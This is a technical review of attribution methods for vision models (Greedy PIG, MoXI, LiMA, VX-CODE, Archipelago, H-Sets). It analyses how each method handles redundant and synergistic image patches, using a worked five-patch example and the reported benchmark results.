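A score is submodular exactly when the pairwise difference Δ_ij(T) is zero or negative for every pair of features in every context. Under a submodular score, features can therefore be redundant but not synergistic. The score is also monotone if adding a feature never lowers it.

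For scores that are monotone and submodular and start at v(∅) = 0, forward greedy search has a well-known guarantee, which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, invoke for image attribution and credit to George Nemhauser and co-authors. The set of k features that the search finds scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score that any k features can reach. The argument takes four steps:

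1. Let S be the current set and OPT the best score of any k features. Adding all k of the best features to S would raise the score by at least OPT − v(S), because no gain is negative.
2. Under submodularity, the separate gains of those k features at S add up to at least their joint gain.
3. At least one of them therefore gains (OPT − v(S))/k or more, and the greedy choice gains at least as much.
4. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT, which is less than OPT/e.

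The second step fails when features have synergy. Patches c and d gain 0.3 together but nothing separately, so it is impossible to tell from their separate gains that they are worth adding. In general, no lower percentage can be guaranteed in place of the 63%. If the rule for c and d were worth 10 instead of 0.3, forward search would still begin with a and e, and that pair would score 0.7 when c and d would score 10.

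There is little reason to expect the class probability of an image classifier to be submodular. The probability is usually close to zero for a nearly empty image, and in that range even features whose effects add up on the logit scale look synergistic. The probability isn't monotone either, since a patch that supports "goose" lowers the probability of "duck". Axiotis and colleagues mention that greedy search also has a constant-factor guarantee under a weaker form of submodularity, but they consider it an open question which assumptions of this kind are realistic for a given application.

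### Greedy PIG

Axiotis and colleagues treat each colour value of a pixel as a feature, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. A complete greedy search over them would need about 11 billion forward passes. Greedy PIG, short for greedy path integrated gradients, uses a gradient calculation to score all candidates together instead of testing each one separately.

The algorithm needs a function g(s), which is the network's output when feature i is faded in to level s_i, between 0 and 1. The user sets the number of rounds and the number z of features to select in each. The set S starts empty and all attributions start at zero. Each round then runs as follows:

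1. Fix the features in S at level 1, and fade all the others in together from 0 to 1.
2. For each unselected feature, average the gradient along this line: â_i = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂s_i dt, evaluated where the features in S are at 1 and the rest are at t.
3. Select the z features with the largest averages.
4. Record these averages as the attributions of the selected features, and add the features to S.

The first round is ordinary integrated gradients. In later rounds, exact copies of a selected feature score zero.

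To run this on the five patches, keep the smooth rule for a and b, and let partly faded c and d contribute 0.3 × x_c x_d and e contribute 0.1 × x_e. With z = 1:

| Round | a | b | c | d | e | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | a |
| 2 | – | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | c |
| 3 | – | 0 | – | 0.3 | 0.1 | d |
| 4 | – | 0 | – | – | 0.1 | e |

Greedy PIG selects a, c and d and reaches 0.9, the best score for three patches, while forward greedy search reaches only 0.7. It selects c in the second round, even though adding c to a alone doesn't raise the score, because d fades in at the same time and gives c a positive gradient. This look-ahead weakens as more features have to act together. For an AND of ten patches, each patch would get only a tenth of the AND's value.

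The bound that relates integrated gradients to marginal gains describes the same effect. Its proof compares the gradient with respect to feature i when all features are at level t with the gradient when only i is at level t. The two differ by t times a sum of mixed second derivatives, and the bound's factor of one half is the average of t from 0 to 1. In later rounds the bound applies to the function that remains once S is fixed, so a feature's score can differ from its marginal gain at S only through interactions among the unselected features. In round 2, c has a score of 0.15 and a marginal gain of 0, so the gap equals the bound, which is half of 0.3. Axiotis and colleagues present such gaps as a weakness of integrated gradients that adaptivity reduces, but in this example the gap also leads the search to c and d.

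They propose a variant, Sequential Gradient, that needs less computation because it replaces the average along the line with one gradient at the line's start, where only S is visible. They found it competitive. Under the smooth rules used here, however, that gradient equals the marginal gain, so the variant, like forward greedy search, picks a and e and then finds no positive gain.

The result also depends on z. With z = 2, the first round selects both a and b, because neither is fixed when the algorithm scores the other. Adaptive selection therefore avoids redundancy with features chosen in earlier rounds, but not among features chosen in the same round.

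Greedy PIG records each feature's score at the time it is selected, so its attributions also need not add up to the change in the model's output, unlike those of integrated gradients. In the table they add up to 0.85, not 1.0, because feature *a* had a score of 0.3 when it was selected but raised the output by 0.6.

The method can also identify a suppressor. In the earlier classifier x_1 − x_2, x_1 is signal plus lighting and x_2 is lighting alone. If a pair of fade levels (s_1, s_2) is scored by the negative mean squared error in predicting the signal, the score with standardized variables is −(s_1 − 1)² − (s_1 − s_2)². Integrated gradients give x_1 an attribution of 1 and x_2 an attribution of 0. The second round fixes x_1 at full strength and gives x_2 an attribution of 1. A one-shot ranking would discard the lighting patch, even though x_1 alone predicts the signal no better than a constant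 guess.

### Greedy PIG on ImageNet

In 2023 Axiotis and colleagues tested the method on 1,466 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, using the pretrained network MobileNetV2. For each method and each of 100 choices of k, they kept the k highest-ranked values, replaced the rest with grey, and recorded the softmax output of the predicted class. They then took the median over images and measured the area under the resulting curve.

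A well-chosen subset may make the network much more confident in the top class than the full image does, so a high probability for that class can misrepresent an uncertain prediction. They therefore also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the output distribution over all classes moves from that of the full image. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal.

| Method | Softmax area (higher is better) | Divergence area (lower is better) |
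|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.264 | 2.081 |
| Averaged over noisy copies of the image | 0.443 | 1.137 |
| Path from a blurred image | 0.190 | 2.081 |
| Path chosen adaptively from gradients | 0.262 | 2.064 |
| Greedy PIG | 0.849 | 0.666 |

The first and third methods have different softmax areas but identical divergence areas to four decimals, which may be a copying error. On a second network, ResNet50, the softmax area was 0.926 for Greedy PIG and 0.394 for integrated gradients.

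Greedy PIG ran 100 rounds of 20 steps and integrated gradients ran 2,000 steps, so both used about 2,000 gradients per image, and extra computation does not explain Greedy PIG's better result. But the ranking rule may have widened the gap. Axiotis and colleagues sorted features by the absolute value of their attribution, so integrated gradients inserted features that counted strongly against the class along with those that counted for it. Greedy PIG always selects the features with the largest signed scores, and they report that it returned no negative attributions in practice. Ranking integrated gradients features by signed score would show how much of the difference comes from adaptivity.

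If the 100 rounds ranked all 150,528 values, each round selected about 1,500 at once. Neighbouring pixels within a batch could still be near-copies, so the large improvement doesn't require fine control of redundancy. The search also maximizes the softmax output that the first curve plots, so it should have an advantage on that curve.

A second test, the pointing game, doesn't have this problem. A tester joins four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid and asks for an explanation of each class in turn. Axiotis and colleagues counted a success when most of the 15,000 highest-ranked values, about a tenth of the image, lay in the correct quarter. Greedy PIG succeeded in 83% of cases and integrated gradients in 66%. The test used only 25 grids with four classes each, so the difference is 17 cases out of 100. The images were also ones that the network classified with high confidence.

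Adaptivity helped much less on tabular data. Axiotis and colleagues retrained a network on the ten highest-ranked columns of an ad-click dataset. Its loss was 0.4641 with the columns chosen by integrated gradients and 0.4629 with those chosen by the single-gradient version of Greedy PIG.

### MoXI and the SET-SUM task

Working with patches instead of colour values makes ordinary greedy search affordable. Sumiyasu and colleagues use it in MoXI, short for Model eXplanation by Interactions. Its insertion rule chooses the patch b that maximizes v(S ∪ {b}), where S is the set already shown. This is forward greedy search, and they use game theory to show what the rule takes into account. The gain of b at S splits into two parts:

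v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) = [v(b) − v(∅)] + [v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) − v(b) + v(∅)]

The first part is the gain from showing b alone. The second is the interaction between b and S, with S treated as a single feature. A ranking by the first part alone ignores the overlap between b and the patches already chosen. Since both parts come from the same few scores, the search does not need to average over all subsets, and the compute it requires grows with the square of the number of patches.

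The deletion rule removes the patch whose removal lowers the score most. Backward greedy search instead removes the least useful patch, to keep the score high. In the five-patch example, the deletion rule first removes c or d, which lowers the score to 0.7, and then e, which lowers it to 0.6. It misses the larger drop to 0.4 that removing a and b together would cause.

Deletion misses redundant pairs for the same reason that insertion misses synergistic ones. If a set is scored by the drop that removing it causes, the redundant pair a and b becomes an AND, and the synergistic pair c and d becomes an OR. A patch that appears in only one of the two orders is therefore a useful finding, and neither order should replace the other.

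Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a task called SET-SUM, in which the score of a set of numbers is the sum of its distinct values. The set {2, 2, 1} scores 3. For the digits 8, 8, 5 and 1, three ways of ordering them give:

| Method | Order | Score after 1, 2, 3 and 4 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Each digit shown alone | 8, 8, 5, 1 | 8, 8, 13, 14 |
| Shapley value | 5, 8, 8, 1 | 5, 13, 13, 14 |
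| Greedy insertion | 8, 5, 1, 8 | 8, 13, 14, 14 |

The first order suffers from crowding out. The second suffers from credit dilution, since each eight gets a Shapley value of only 4. Greedy insertion reaches the full score with three digits.

For the visual version, Sumiyasu and colleagues arranged four handwritten digits in a grid and trained a network to output the sum of the distinct ones. They built the 10,000 test images so that the largest digit always appeared twice, which they describe as the most favourable case for a method that uses interactions. MoXI's patches gave higher accuracy than either ranking when two or three digits were visible. The SET-SUM score is also monotone and submodular, so the task tests how a search handles duplicates but not how it handles synergy.

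### MoXI on ImageNet

The main experiment, published in 2024, used a small vision transformer and 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, one per class. Each method ranked an image's 196 patches, and masking removed a patch's token. With 4% of the patches visible, about eight, the network classified 90% of the images correctly when MoXI chose the patches. Accuracy was 25% with the patches that had the highest Shapley values, estimated from 200 sampled subsets. Two methods that calculate importance from the network's internal values did worse. Accuracy was 2% with Grad-CAM, which weights internal feature maps by their gradients, and 4% with attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers.

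Hiding the first 10% of patches in MoXI's deletion order lowered accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% for Grad-CAM and attention rollout. MoXI had an advantage in this comparison because it used separate orders for insertion and deletion, while each competing method had to use a single order for both.

Sumiyasu and colleagues report that an insertion search can stop once the correct class has the highest probability, even if that probability is very low. The prediction may then change several times as more patches appear. They suggest requiring a minimum probability before the search stops, which would make the selected sets larger.

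Early stopping also explains the short running time. The median search took six insertion steps, or 1,161 forward passes, and ten deletion steps. Insertion took 0.6 seconds per image and deletion took 1.3 seconds, compared with 17.9 seconds for sampled Shapley values. However, the Shapley calculation scored every patch, while MoXI stopped after a few.

Insertion often selected part of the object and part of the background, such as a duck and the water around it, while deletion concentrated on the object. Sumiyasu and colleagues conclude from the insertion maps that the classifier requires both object and background. The maps support only the weaker claim that a piece of background raised the probability more than any further piece of the object would have. The classifier doesn't require that particular pair of patches if other pairs produce an equally high probability.

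To check that the deletion results did not depend on masking, they kept the patches in place and corrupted them with noise, fog and other common disturbances. Corrupting patches in MoXI's order still lowered accuracy fastest, except with adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes designed to mislead the network. With those, attention rollout's order lowered accuracy slightly more.

### LiMA

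Chen and colleagues search over still larger features. Their method, LiMA, usually divides an image into 49 superpixels and orders them with a score that has four parts:

- Consistency compares the network's internal features for the kept regions with a target direction for the class, using the cosine of the angle between them.
- Collaboration is 1 minus the same cosine for the regions left out, so it is high when removing the selected regions destroys the evidence.
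- Confidence is high when the output probabilities concentrate on few classes.
- Effectiveness adds up each selected region's distance to its nearest neighbour in feature space, which favours varied regions.

The weights are 20, 5, 0.05 and 0.01, so the first two parts dominate. These two parts combine the insertion and deletion views in a single order. If v replaces the cosine in the five-patch example, LiMA selects a first and then b, whose gain of 3 exceeds e's gain of 2.5. Patch b adds nothing to the visible evidence, but hiding both copies removes the cue. This order improves the deletion curve but worsens the insertion curve.

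Chen and colleagues prove that the combined score is monotone and submodular, assuming each added region contributes to the interpretation. The result can't hold for every network. With v in place of the cosine, the pairwise difference of c and d is 20 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.3 = 4.5, which is synergy and so violates submodularity. In their own measurements, adding one region along LiMA's insertion paths for misclassified images sometimes lowered the class probability by more than 0.5. The proof covers the combined score, not this probability, so it guarantees nothing about the curves they use to evaluate the method.

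LiMA saves time by building its order of regions from both ends. In each round, it tests every unranked region as an addition to the front of the order and keeps the best one. It then takes the n_p regions with the lowest gains in that test and moves to the back the one that gives the lowest score when combined with the regions already there. With 49 regions and n_p = 8, this takes about 768 evaluations instead of 1,225.

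The risk is that a low gain early in the search may reflect a missing partner. In the five-patch example, the first round of a two-way search on v selects a and may send c to the back, since c gains nothing yet. With n_p = 1 the first four patches are then a, b, d and e, which score 0.7 instead of 1.0. Tests on ImageBind, a large model trained on several kinds of data, show a similar cost:

| Search | Insertion area | Deletion area | Seconds per image |
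|---|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 0.810 | 0.126 | 32 |
| Two-way, n_p = 1 | 0.645 | 0.205 | 16 |
| Two-way, n_p = 8 | 0.746 | 0.128 | 20 |
| Two-way, n_p = 16 | 0.754 | 0.127 | 25 |

Plain greedy search gave the best curves throughout. The standard setting of 8 is 12 seconds faster, but its insertion area is 0.06 lower. In another test, which varied the score, consistency alone gave an insertion area of 0.632 and a deletion area of 0.257, collaboration alone gave 0.560 and 0.103, and the two together gave 0.740 and 0.129. Adding collaboration to consistency therefore improved insertion as well as deletion. A plausible reason for the insertion gain is that collaboration measures regions in a nearly full image, where a region such as c has an effect before its partner enters the selected set.

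Chen and colleagues compared LiMA with other methods on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per model. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, LiMA did better than RISE on both insertion area (0.744 against 0.535) and deletion area (0.093 against 0.162, where lower is better). The search finds good orders, but the importance values attached to them are less convincing. On μFidelity, the correlation between the importance a method assigns to hidden regions and the resulting drop in output, LiMA barely beat RISE on CLIP, with 0.333 against 0.324. On an ordinary ResNet-101 it scored 0.420, well below the 0.581 of the attribution method from *Making Sense of Dependence*.

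LiMA can also look for the cause of an error. For images that CLIP misclassified, Chen and colleagues searched for regions that support the correct label. LiMA found sets of regions, covering at most a quarter of the image, that gave this label an average probability of 0.57, compared with 0.27 for RISE. The regions outside such a set may have misled the model, because removing them restores the correct label, though removing other regions might also restore it.

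### Patch search for object detectors

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with class probabilities, so a search needs a different subset score. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) compares the detection being explained, taken from the full image, with every box the detector proposes for a masked image. Each proposal's score is the overlap of the two boxes (their shared area divided by their combined area) times the cosine similarity between their class probabilities. The subset score v(S) is the highest of these scores.

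VX-CODE extends MoXI by adding or removing r patches in each step. With r = 2, it solves both problems in the five-patch example. Insertion selects a and e, then c and d, reaching a score of 1.0 with four patches. Deletion removes a and b first. It would still fail on an AND of three patches, and the computation increases steeply, since 256 patches form 32,640 pairs in the first step alone.

VX-CODE uses two shortcuts to reduce this computation. It combines only the 30 patches with the best individual scores in each step, and it returns to single patches once it has ranked the first 10%. In a test on 50 detections with r = 2, the shortcuts cut the time per detection from 768 to 96 seconds with almost no change in the curves. But the first shortcut can discard both members of a pair like c and d before testing them together. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Explaining Object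 Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* states the underlying assumption that combining patches with little individual effect is pointless, although these are the pairs that single-patch search misses.

Perhaps for this reason, larger steps improved the results only slightly. Yamauchi and colleagues tested 1,000 confident detections by DETR, a transformer-based detector, on everyday photographs. VX-CODE's insertion area was 0.904 for r = 1 and 0.909 for r = 3, compared with 0.871 for the best competing method. On a second dataset with another detector, Faster R-CNN, VX-CODE reached 0.850 even with r = 3, while the same competitor reached 0.890. The small gain from larger r could mean that pure synergy is rare in these detectors or that the shortcuts hide it. The problem does occur, since the 2026 supplement mentions cases in which single-patch search failed to identify important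 patches.

Yamauchi and colleagues also trained a detector to rely on a synergy. In its training pictures, 70% of the objects had a square marker outside the upper right corner of their box. For the other 30%, they removed both the marker and the label, so the detector learned to look for object and marker together. On 50 detected aeroplanes, VX-CODE with r = 1 had an insertion area of 0.891, and the next best method had 0.796. Its deletion area of 0.034 was worse than the 0.014 of D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, whose maps highlighted only the marker. An AND would produce both results, because restoring the detection requires both parts, while hiding either one destroys it. Single-patch search found both parts here, so at least one of them presumably changed the score on its own, unlike c and d.

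The 2026 version also adapts the grid to the object, using 24 by 24 patches for small objects and 8 by 8 for large ones. Its supplement describes Visual Precision Search, another greedy patch search for object detection models, as essentially similar to VX-CODE's insertion. It leaves the approach's theoretical accuracy to future work and stresses that the aim is to find important regions, not to approximate Shapley values.

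### From an order to a heat map

Methods differ in how they turn a path's order and gains into colours. For insertion, VX-CODE gives the first patch an importance of 1 and every later patch 1 minus the score reached before it was added. In the five-patch example, if forward search selects a and e and then breaks the three-way tie in favour of b, the importance values are 1.0 for a, 0.4 for e and 0.3 for each of b, c and d, so the redundant copy gets the same colour as the pair that supplies the missing 0.3.

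LiMA gives the first region a fixed importance. Each later region gets the previous region's importance minus the size of the change in LiMA's consistency and collaboration scores when the new region is added. An irrelevant region changes neither score, so it gets the same importance as the region before it. The colours in both kinds of map depend heavily on a patch's position in the order, so a reader who wants to know what each patch added also needs the list of gains.

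## Methods that look for interacting sets directly

Forward greedy search passes over patches c and d because neither raises the score without the other. One remedy is to test combinations of patches, but there are too many to test them all. A 14 by 14 grid has 196 patches, which form 19,110 pairs, about 1.2 million triples and about 60 million sets of four. In total there are 2^196 subsets, a number with 60 digits. Tsang and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that the number of tests needed to check each combination separately grows exponentially with the size of the combinations.

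Two methods for images, Archipelago and H-Sets, test only pairs and build larger sets from pairs that overlap. This works in principle because every pair inside an interacting set also interacts. But a pair may interact only in certain contexts, so the result depends on which other patches are visible during the test. For example, if a classifier responds only when ten patches are all visible, any two of them interact only when the other eight are visible.

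Work on language models has tried other ways to reduce the number of tests. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a predecessor, SPEX, that assumes only a few sets interact. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features but needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* needs fewer runs because it exploits the observation that large interactions in these models usually come with interactions among their subsets.

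### How Archipelago finds and scores sets

Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues published in 2020, needs only the network's output on masked images. On photographs, its features are superpixels and its output is the class logit. It works as follows:

1. For each pair, compute the pairwise difference in two contexts, once with all other superpixels hidden and once with all of them visible.
2. Square the two differences and average them: strength_ij = ½ [Δ_ij(∅)² + Δ_ij(all others)²].
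3. Keep the strongest pairs, merge those that share a superpixel, and treat every remaining superpixel as a set of its own.
4. Score each set I by showing it alone: φ(I) = v(I) − v(∅).

For 196 patches, the first step takes 38,614 forward passes, since most of the scores serve many pairs.

Because of the squaring, redundancy counts as much as synergy, and interactions with opposite signs in the two contexts can't cancel. In the classifier that needs any two of a dog's ears, nose and eyes, each pair has a Shapley interaction index of zero because its interactions do cancel. Archipelago instead gives each pair a strength of 1 and merges the three parts into one set.

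The two contexts also suit large sets. An AND of any size shows up in the full image, where removing any member destroys the effect, and an OR of any size shows up in the empty image. Tsang and colleagues present the two contexts as a way to estimate, with little computation, the average interaction over all contexts, in which each other feature is visible with probability one half. But in an AND of 20 features, a pair interacts only when the other 18 are all visible, which happens in one of 262,144 contexts. The average would therefore be close to zero, so the two contexts are better described as a deliberate choice of where to test for interactions.

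In the five-patch example, the pair a and b has an interaction strength of 0.36, c and d have 0.09, and all other pairs have zero. Archipelago therefore returns {a, b} with a score of 0.6, {c, d} with 0.3 and {e} with 0.1. The scores add up to 1.0, and every patch is included. But the output would be the same if the classifier needed both a and b. Neither the squared strength nor the set score shows whether the members of a set replace each other or depend on each other, so a user also has to look at the signed differences.

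Tsang and colleagues deliberately leave the sign of the interaction out of the score. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" each lower the sentiment, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Their pairwise difference is therefore positive, and an index that used it as the pair's importance would colour two negative words as positive.

### Archipelago's experiments on images

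The main image experiment used ResNet152, a network trained on ImageNet, and photographs from MS COCO, a dataset in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. Tsang and colleagues scored the outlined segments and measured how well the scores separated segments of the predicted class from the others. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For the highest and lowest 10% of scores, the results were:

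| Method | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|
| Archipelago's set score | 0.919 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.786 |
| A surrogate model with interaction terms | 0.712 |
| Drop when the segment is removed from the full image | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.626 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.530 |

The sets in this test came from human outlines, so it evaluates the formula v(I) − v(∅) and not the search for interacting sets. The labels also mark where the object is, which may differ from what the network uses. If a classifier recognizes ducks by the water, a correct explanation would score badly. The test also puts the two interaction indices at a disadvantage, because they measure how far a pair departs from additivity, and a segment can contain strong evidence without any such departure.

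The evidence for the search itself comes from four artificial functions of 40 variables. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on all four. Five competing detectors did well on a function made of products, and four of them, including the Shapley interaction index, ranked its pairs perfectly. On the other three functions, Integrated Hessians has no results and the remaining four competitors did no better, or little better, than guessing. Those three functions contain ANDs of up to 20 features that only respond in the contexts Archipelago tests, so the result confirms that Archipelago finds the kind of interaction it was designed for.

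On 100 ImageNet photographs, Tsang and colleagues also checked how much the list of strongest pairs changed as they added contexts. The list from the full image alone had little in common with the list from the full and nearly empty images together, so the nearly empty image contributed mostly different pairs. Adding a third, randomly masked context changed the list much less. They take this as support for using only two contexts, though random masks may also have little influence because the logit, and therefore any difference between logits, is smaller when the object is half hidden.

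### Interactions that Archipelago misses

Archipelago assumes that interactions among more than three features never require some of those features to be visible and others hidden. Tsang and colleagues argue that a blank region means nothing and so is unlikely to interact with anything. The assumption fails for a classifier that accepts partial evidence, such as one that returns 1 if at least three of an animal's five parts are visible and 0 otherwise. For any pair of parts, the four scores are all 0 when the other parts are hidden and all 1 when they are visible. Both differences are therefore zero for every pair, even though Archipelago has computed the scores of all 32 subsets. It then leaves each part as a separate set with a score of 0, while the full image scores 1.

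Archipelago's scores also depend on how many pairs it keeps. Tsang and colleagues prove that the set scores add up to v(N) − v(∅) when the sets cover all interactions, but their image displays keep only the five strongest pairs. If Archipelago kept only the strongest pair in the five-patch example, c and d would each score 0 and the total would be 0.7. Keeping every pair with a non-zero difference isn't practical either, because almost all superpixels in a trained network probably interact a little, and merging would then produce one set that covers the whole image. Merging can also join features that don't interact. If i interacts with j and j with k, all three end up in one set, even when i and k have purely additive effects.

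### How H-Sets grows a set of pixels

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, replace the masked images with second derivatives, which lets them work with single pixels. An earlier version, *Hessian Sets*, covered only pairwise interactions and reported first experiments on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The newer method builds each set in these steps:

1. Divide the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network.
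2. Choose as the seed the pixel with the highest integrated gradients score that lies in a segment.
3. Compute the seed's row of the Hessian, which contains the mixed second derivatives of the class logit with respect to the seed and every other pixel.
4. Add the pixels whose entry exceeds a threshold μ, set to 0.5.
5. If the set is still smaller than a limit ν, use the added pixels as new seeds and repeat. The limit is 2,000 features for ImageNet.
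6. Discard the seed's segment and start again from the best remaining pixel, until there are five sets.

Computing single rows avoids the full Hessian of all pixel pairs.

The role of the segments is unclear. Mehrotra and colleagues write that SAM makes merges more likely within one region, but the algorithm in the conference supplement to *H-Sets* (2026) uses the segments only to choose seeds and can merge pixels from anywhere in the image.

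Second derivatives also require a smooth network. Integrated Hessians replaces ReLU with SoftPlus, but Mehrotra and colleagues found that this gave noisy interactions, so they chose another function. The formula they print is close to 1 for large positive inputs, so it approximates the slope of a ReLU rather than the ReLU itself. It presumably replaces that slope during backpropagation.

Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessian can underestimate interactions where the network is locally flat, so they use it only to detect sets, not to score them. But separating the two steps doesn't solve the problem, because an interaction with a vanishing second derivative never passes the detection threshold.

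### The positive threshold and redundancy

Step 4 of H-Sets keeps only entries above a positive threshold. For pixels brighter than a black baseline, a positive second derivative indicates synergy and a negative one indicates redundancy, so H-Sets discards redundant pairs however strongly they interact. The test in the survey by Tsang and colleagues squares the derivative, so it detects interactions of either sign. Mehrotra and colleagues state the test without the square. They justify the threshold as a way to merge only strongly coupled features, but that would equally justify a threshold on the absolute value. They give no reason for excluding negative entries.

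Image preprocessing complicates this further, because software for these networks often standardizes pixel values, which makes dark pixels negative. The extra effect of showing two pixels together is roughly the second derivative times both pixels' differences from the baseline. If one difference is positive and the other negative, a positive entry indicates redundancy. The threshold then selects a mixture of synergistic and redundant pairs that depends on the pixels' brightness.

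### How H-Sets scores a set

To score a set, H-Sets fades the whole image in from black and measures how fast the logit changes in the direction of the set's pixels. Let a_T be the vector that contains x_i − x′_i for the pixels in a subset T and zero elsewhere, and let |a_T| be its length. The directional score of T is

D(T) = ∫₀¹ | ∇f(x′ + α(x − x′)) · a_T | / |a_T| dα

and the score of a set is the sum of D(T) over 50 to 100 randomly drawn subsets T. If the expression inside the absolute value keeps its sign along the path, D(T) is the absolute sum of the integrated gradients scores in T, divided by |a_T|. In that case the set score contains no information about interactions beyond what integrated gradients already provide.

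Mehrotra and colleagues call the sum an estimate of the set's Harsanyi dividend. They define the dividend correctly, with signs that alternate with subset size, but omit the signs from both the formula for the set score and the published algorithm without explaining why. Under the smooth rule for a and b, D is 0.3 for each patch and 0.42 for the pair. The score of {a, b} over all subsets would be 1.02, while its dividend is −0.6. Restoring the signs wouldn't repair the formula, because a set's integrated gradients score is the sum of its features' scores. The alternating sum is therefore zero for any set of two or more features, apart from effects of the division by |a_T| and the absolute value.

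The formula makes more sense if D(T) stands for a dividend and the set score for the total value of the set. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest this reading when they explain that the absolute value makes the scores compatible with a positive game, one without negative dividends. But assuming a positive game rules out redundancy. Superadditivity, one of the axioms they claim for the method, requires the union of two disjoint sets to score at least the sum of their scores, so two copies of a cue, each worth 0.6, would have to score at least 1.2 together.

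The absolute value also conflicts with two other axioms in *H-Sets*. For f = −x_1 with baseline 0 and input 1, the output changes by −1. The set {1} has a positive score, although *H-Sets* states that the scores add up to no more than the change in output. The score is also the same as for f = x_1, whereas linearity requires it to change sign. The algorithm in the paper's supplement omits the absolute value, which would restore linearity, but then scores can be negative and the game is no longer positive.

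### The two methods on the five patches

We can apply H-Sets to the five-patch example by taking derivatives of the smooth rules from Greedy PIG. We use a lower threshold of 0.2 because the scores are small, and we assume that patches c and d share a segment while each other patch has its own.

| Patches | Second derivative | Archipelago | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | −0.6 | one set, 0.6 | two separate sets, 0.3 each |
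| c, d | +0.3 | one set, 0.3 | one set, 0.51 |
| e | none | alone, 0.1 | alone, 0.1 |

H-Sets finds the synergistic pair {c, d}, which forward greedy search misses, but it does not detect that a and b belong together. If a and b lay in the same segment, b would not appear at all, because H-Sets discards the segment after using a as the seed. It also ranks {c, d} above the cue that is worth twice as much, partly because its scores are sums over all subsets and a pair has more subsets than a single patch. Drawing the same number of subsets for every set removes this advantage, and a and b then rank slightly above {c, d}.

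### H-Sets on photographs

Mehrotra and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on ImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, using 1,000 correctly classified images. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, which replaces pixels, from the most to the least important, with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels and records the average drop in the network's output. They compared H-Sets with MoXI, Archipelago, integrated gradients and two methods that search for influential changes to the image. Neither of the last two methods ever came first. The supplementary experiments add DeepLIFT, a single-feature method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image.

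| Network, dataset | Integrated gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| VGG16, CUB | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| ResNet101, CUB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
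| DenseNet121, CUB | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| MobileNetV3, CUB | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

H-Sets has the best score in six of the eight rows. DeepLIFT is clearly better on two ImageNet networks, although it ignores interactions. On the bird photographs, integrated gradients score within 0.05 of H-Sets. They also beat Archipelago on all four networks and MoXI on three.

A second measure of faithfulness gives weaker support for H-Sets. It correlates the average importance of random groups of features with the change in the logit when those features are removed. Most of the correlations are close to zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 or more. H-Sets has a clear lead only on ResNet101 with ImageNet, where it reached 0.25 and no other method exceeded 0.01. On DenseNet121, other methods scored higher than H-Sets on both datasets, although Mehrotra and colleagues write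 that H-Sets consistently outperforms the other methods on this measure.

H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with 6 to 14 for Archipelago, 10 to 21 for MoXI and less than 0.3 for integrated gradients. Mehrotra and colleagues also say that adapting the method to vision transformers is not straightforward, because they work with tokens.

### Size limits, segments and seeds

The heat maps of H-Sets are sparser than most of the others, as measured by the Gini index, which is close to 1 when a few pixels hold all the importance. This result follows mainly from the size limit. If k of d values are equal and the rest are zero, the index is 1 − k/d. For an image with 150,528 colour values and five full sets, the formula closely predicts what Mehrotra and colleagues measured with MobileNetV3 on ImageNet:

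| Size limit ν | Predicted Gini index | Measured Gini index | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The match suggests that the sets usually grow until they reach the size limit. This would also explain why changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 made little difference, which Mehrotra and colleagues interpret as a sign that the method reliably finds meaningful interactions. If the sets stop growing only because they reach the limit, their borders do not show where the interaction ends. Faithfulness was highest with the smallest sets, so the pixels added later did not improve it.

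Removing segmentation lowered ROAD from 0.26 to 0.18 for ResNet101 on ImageNet and from 0.65 to 0.56 for DenseNet121 on CUB. ROAD changed by no more than 0.01 for the other three ImageNet networks and rose slightly for MobileNetV3 on CUB. To check that SAM does not force the explanation onto recognizable objects, Mehrotra and colleagues also trained a classifier on digits with a decoy patch that indicated the class. H-Sets highlighted the patch, but the only evidence for this is example images.

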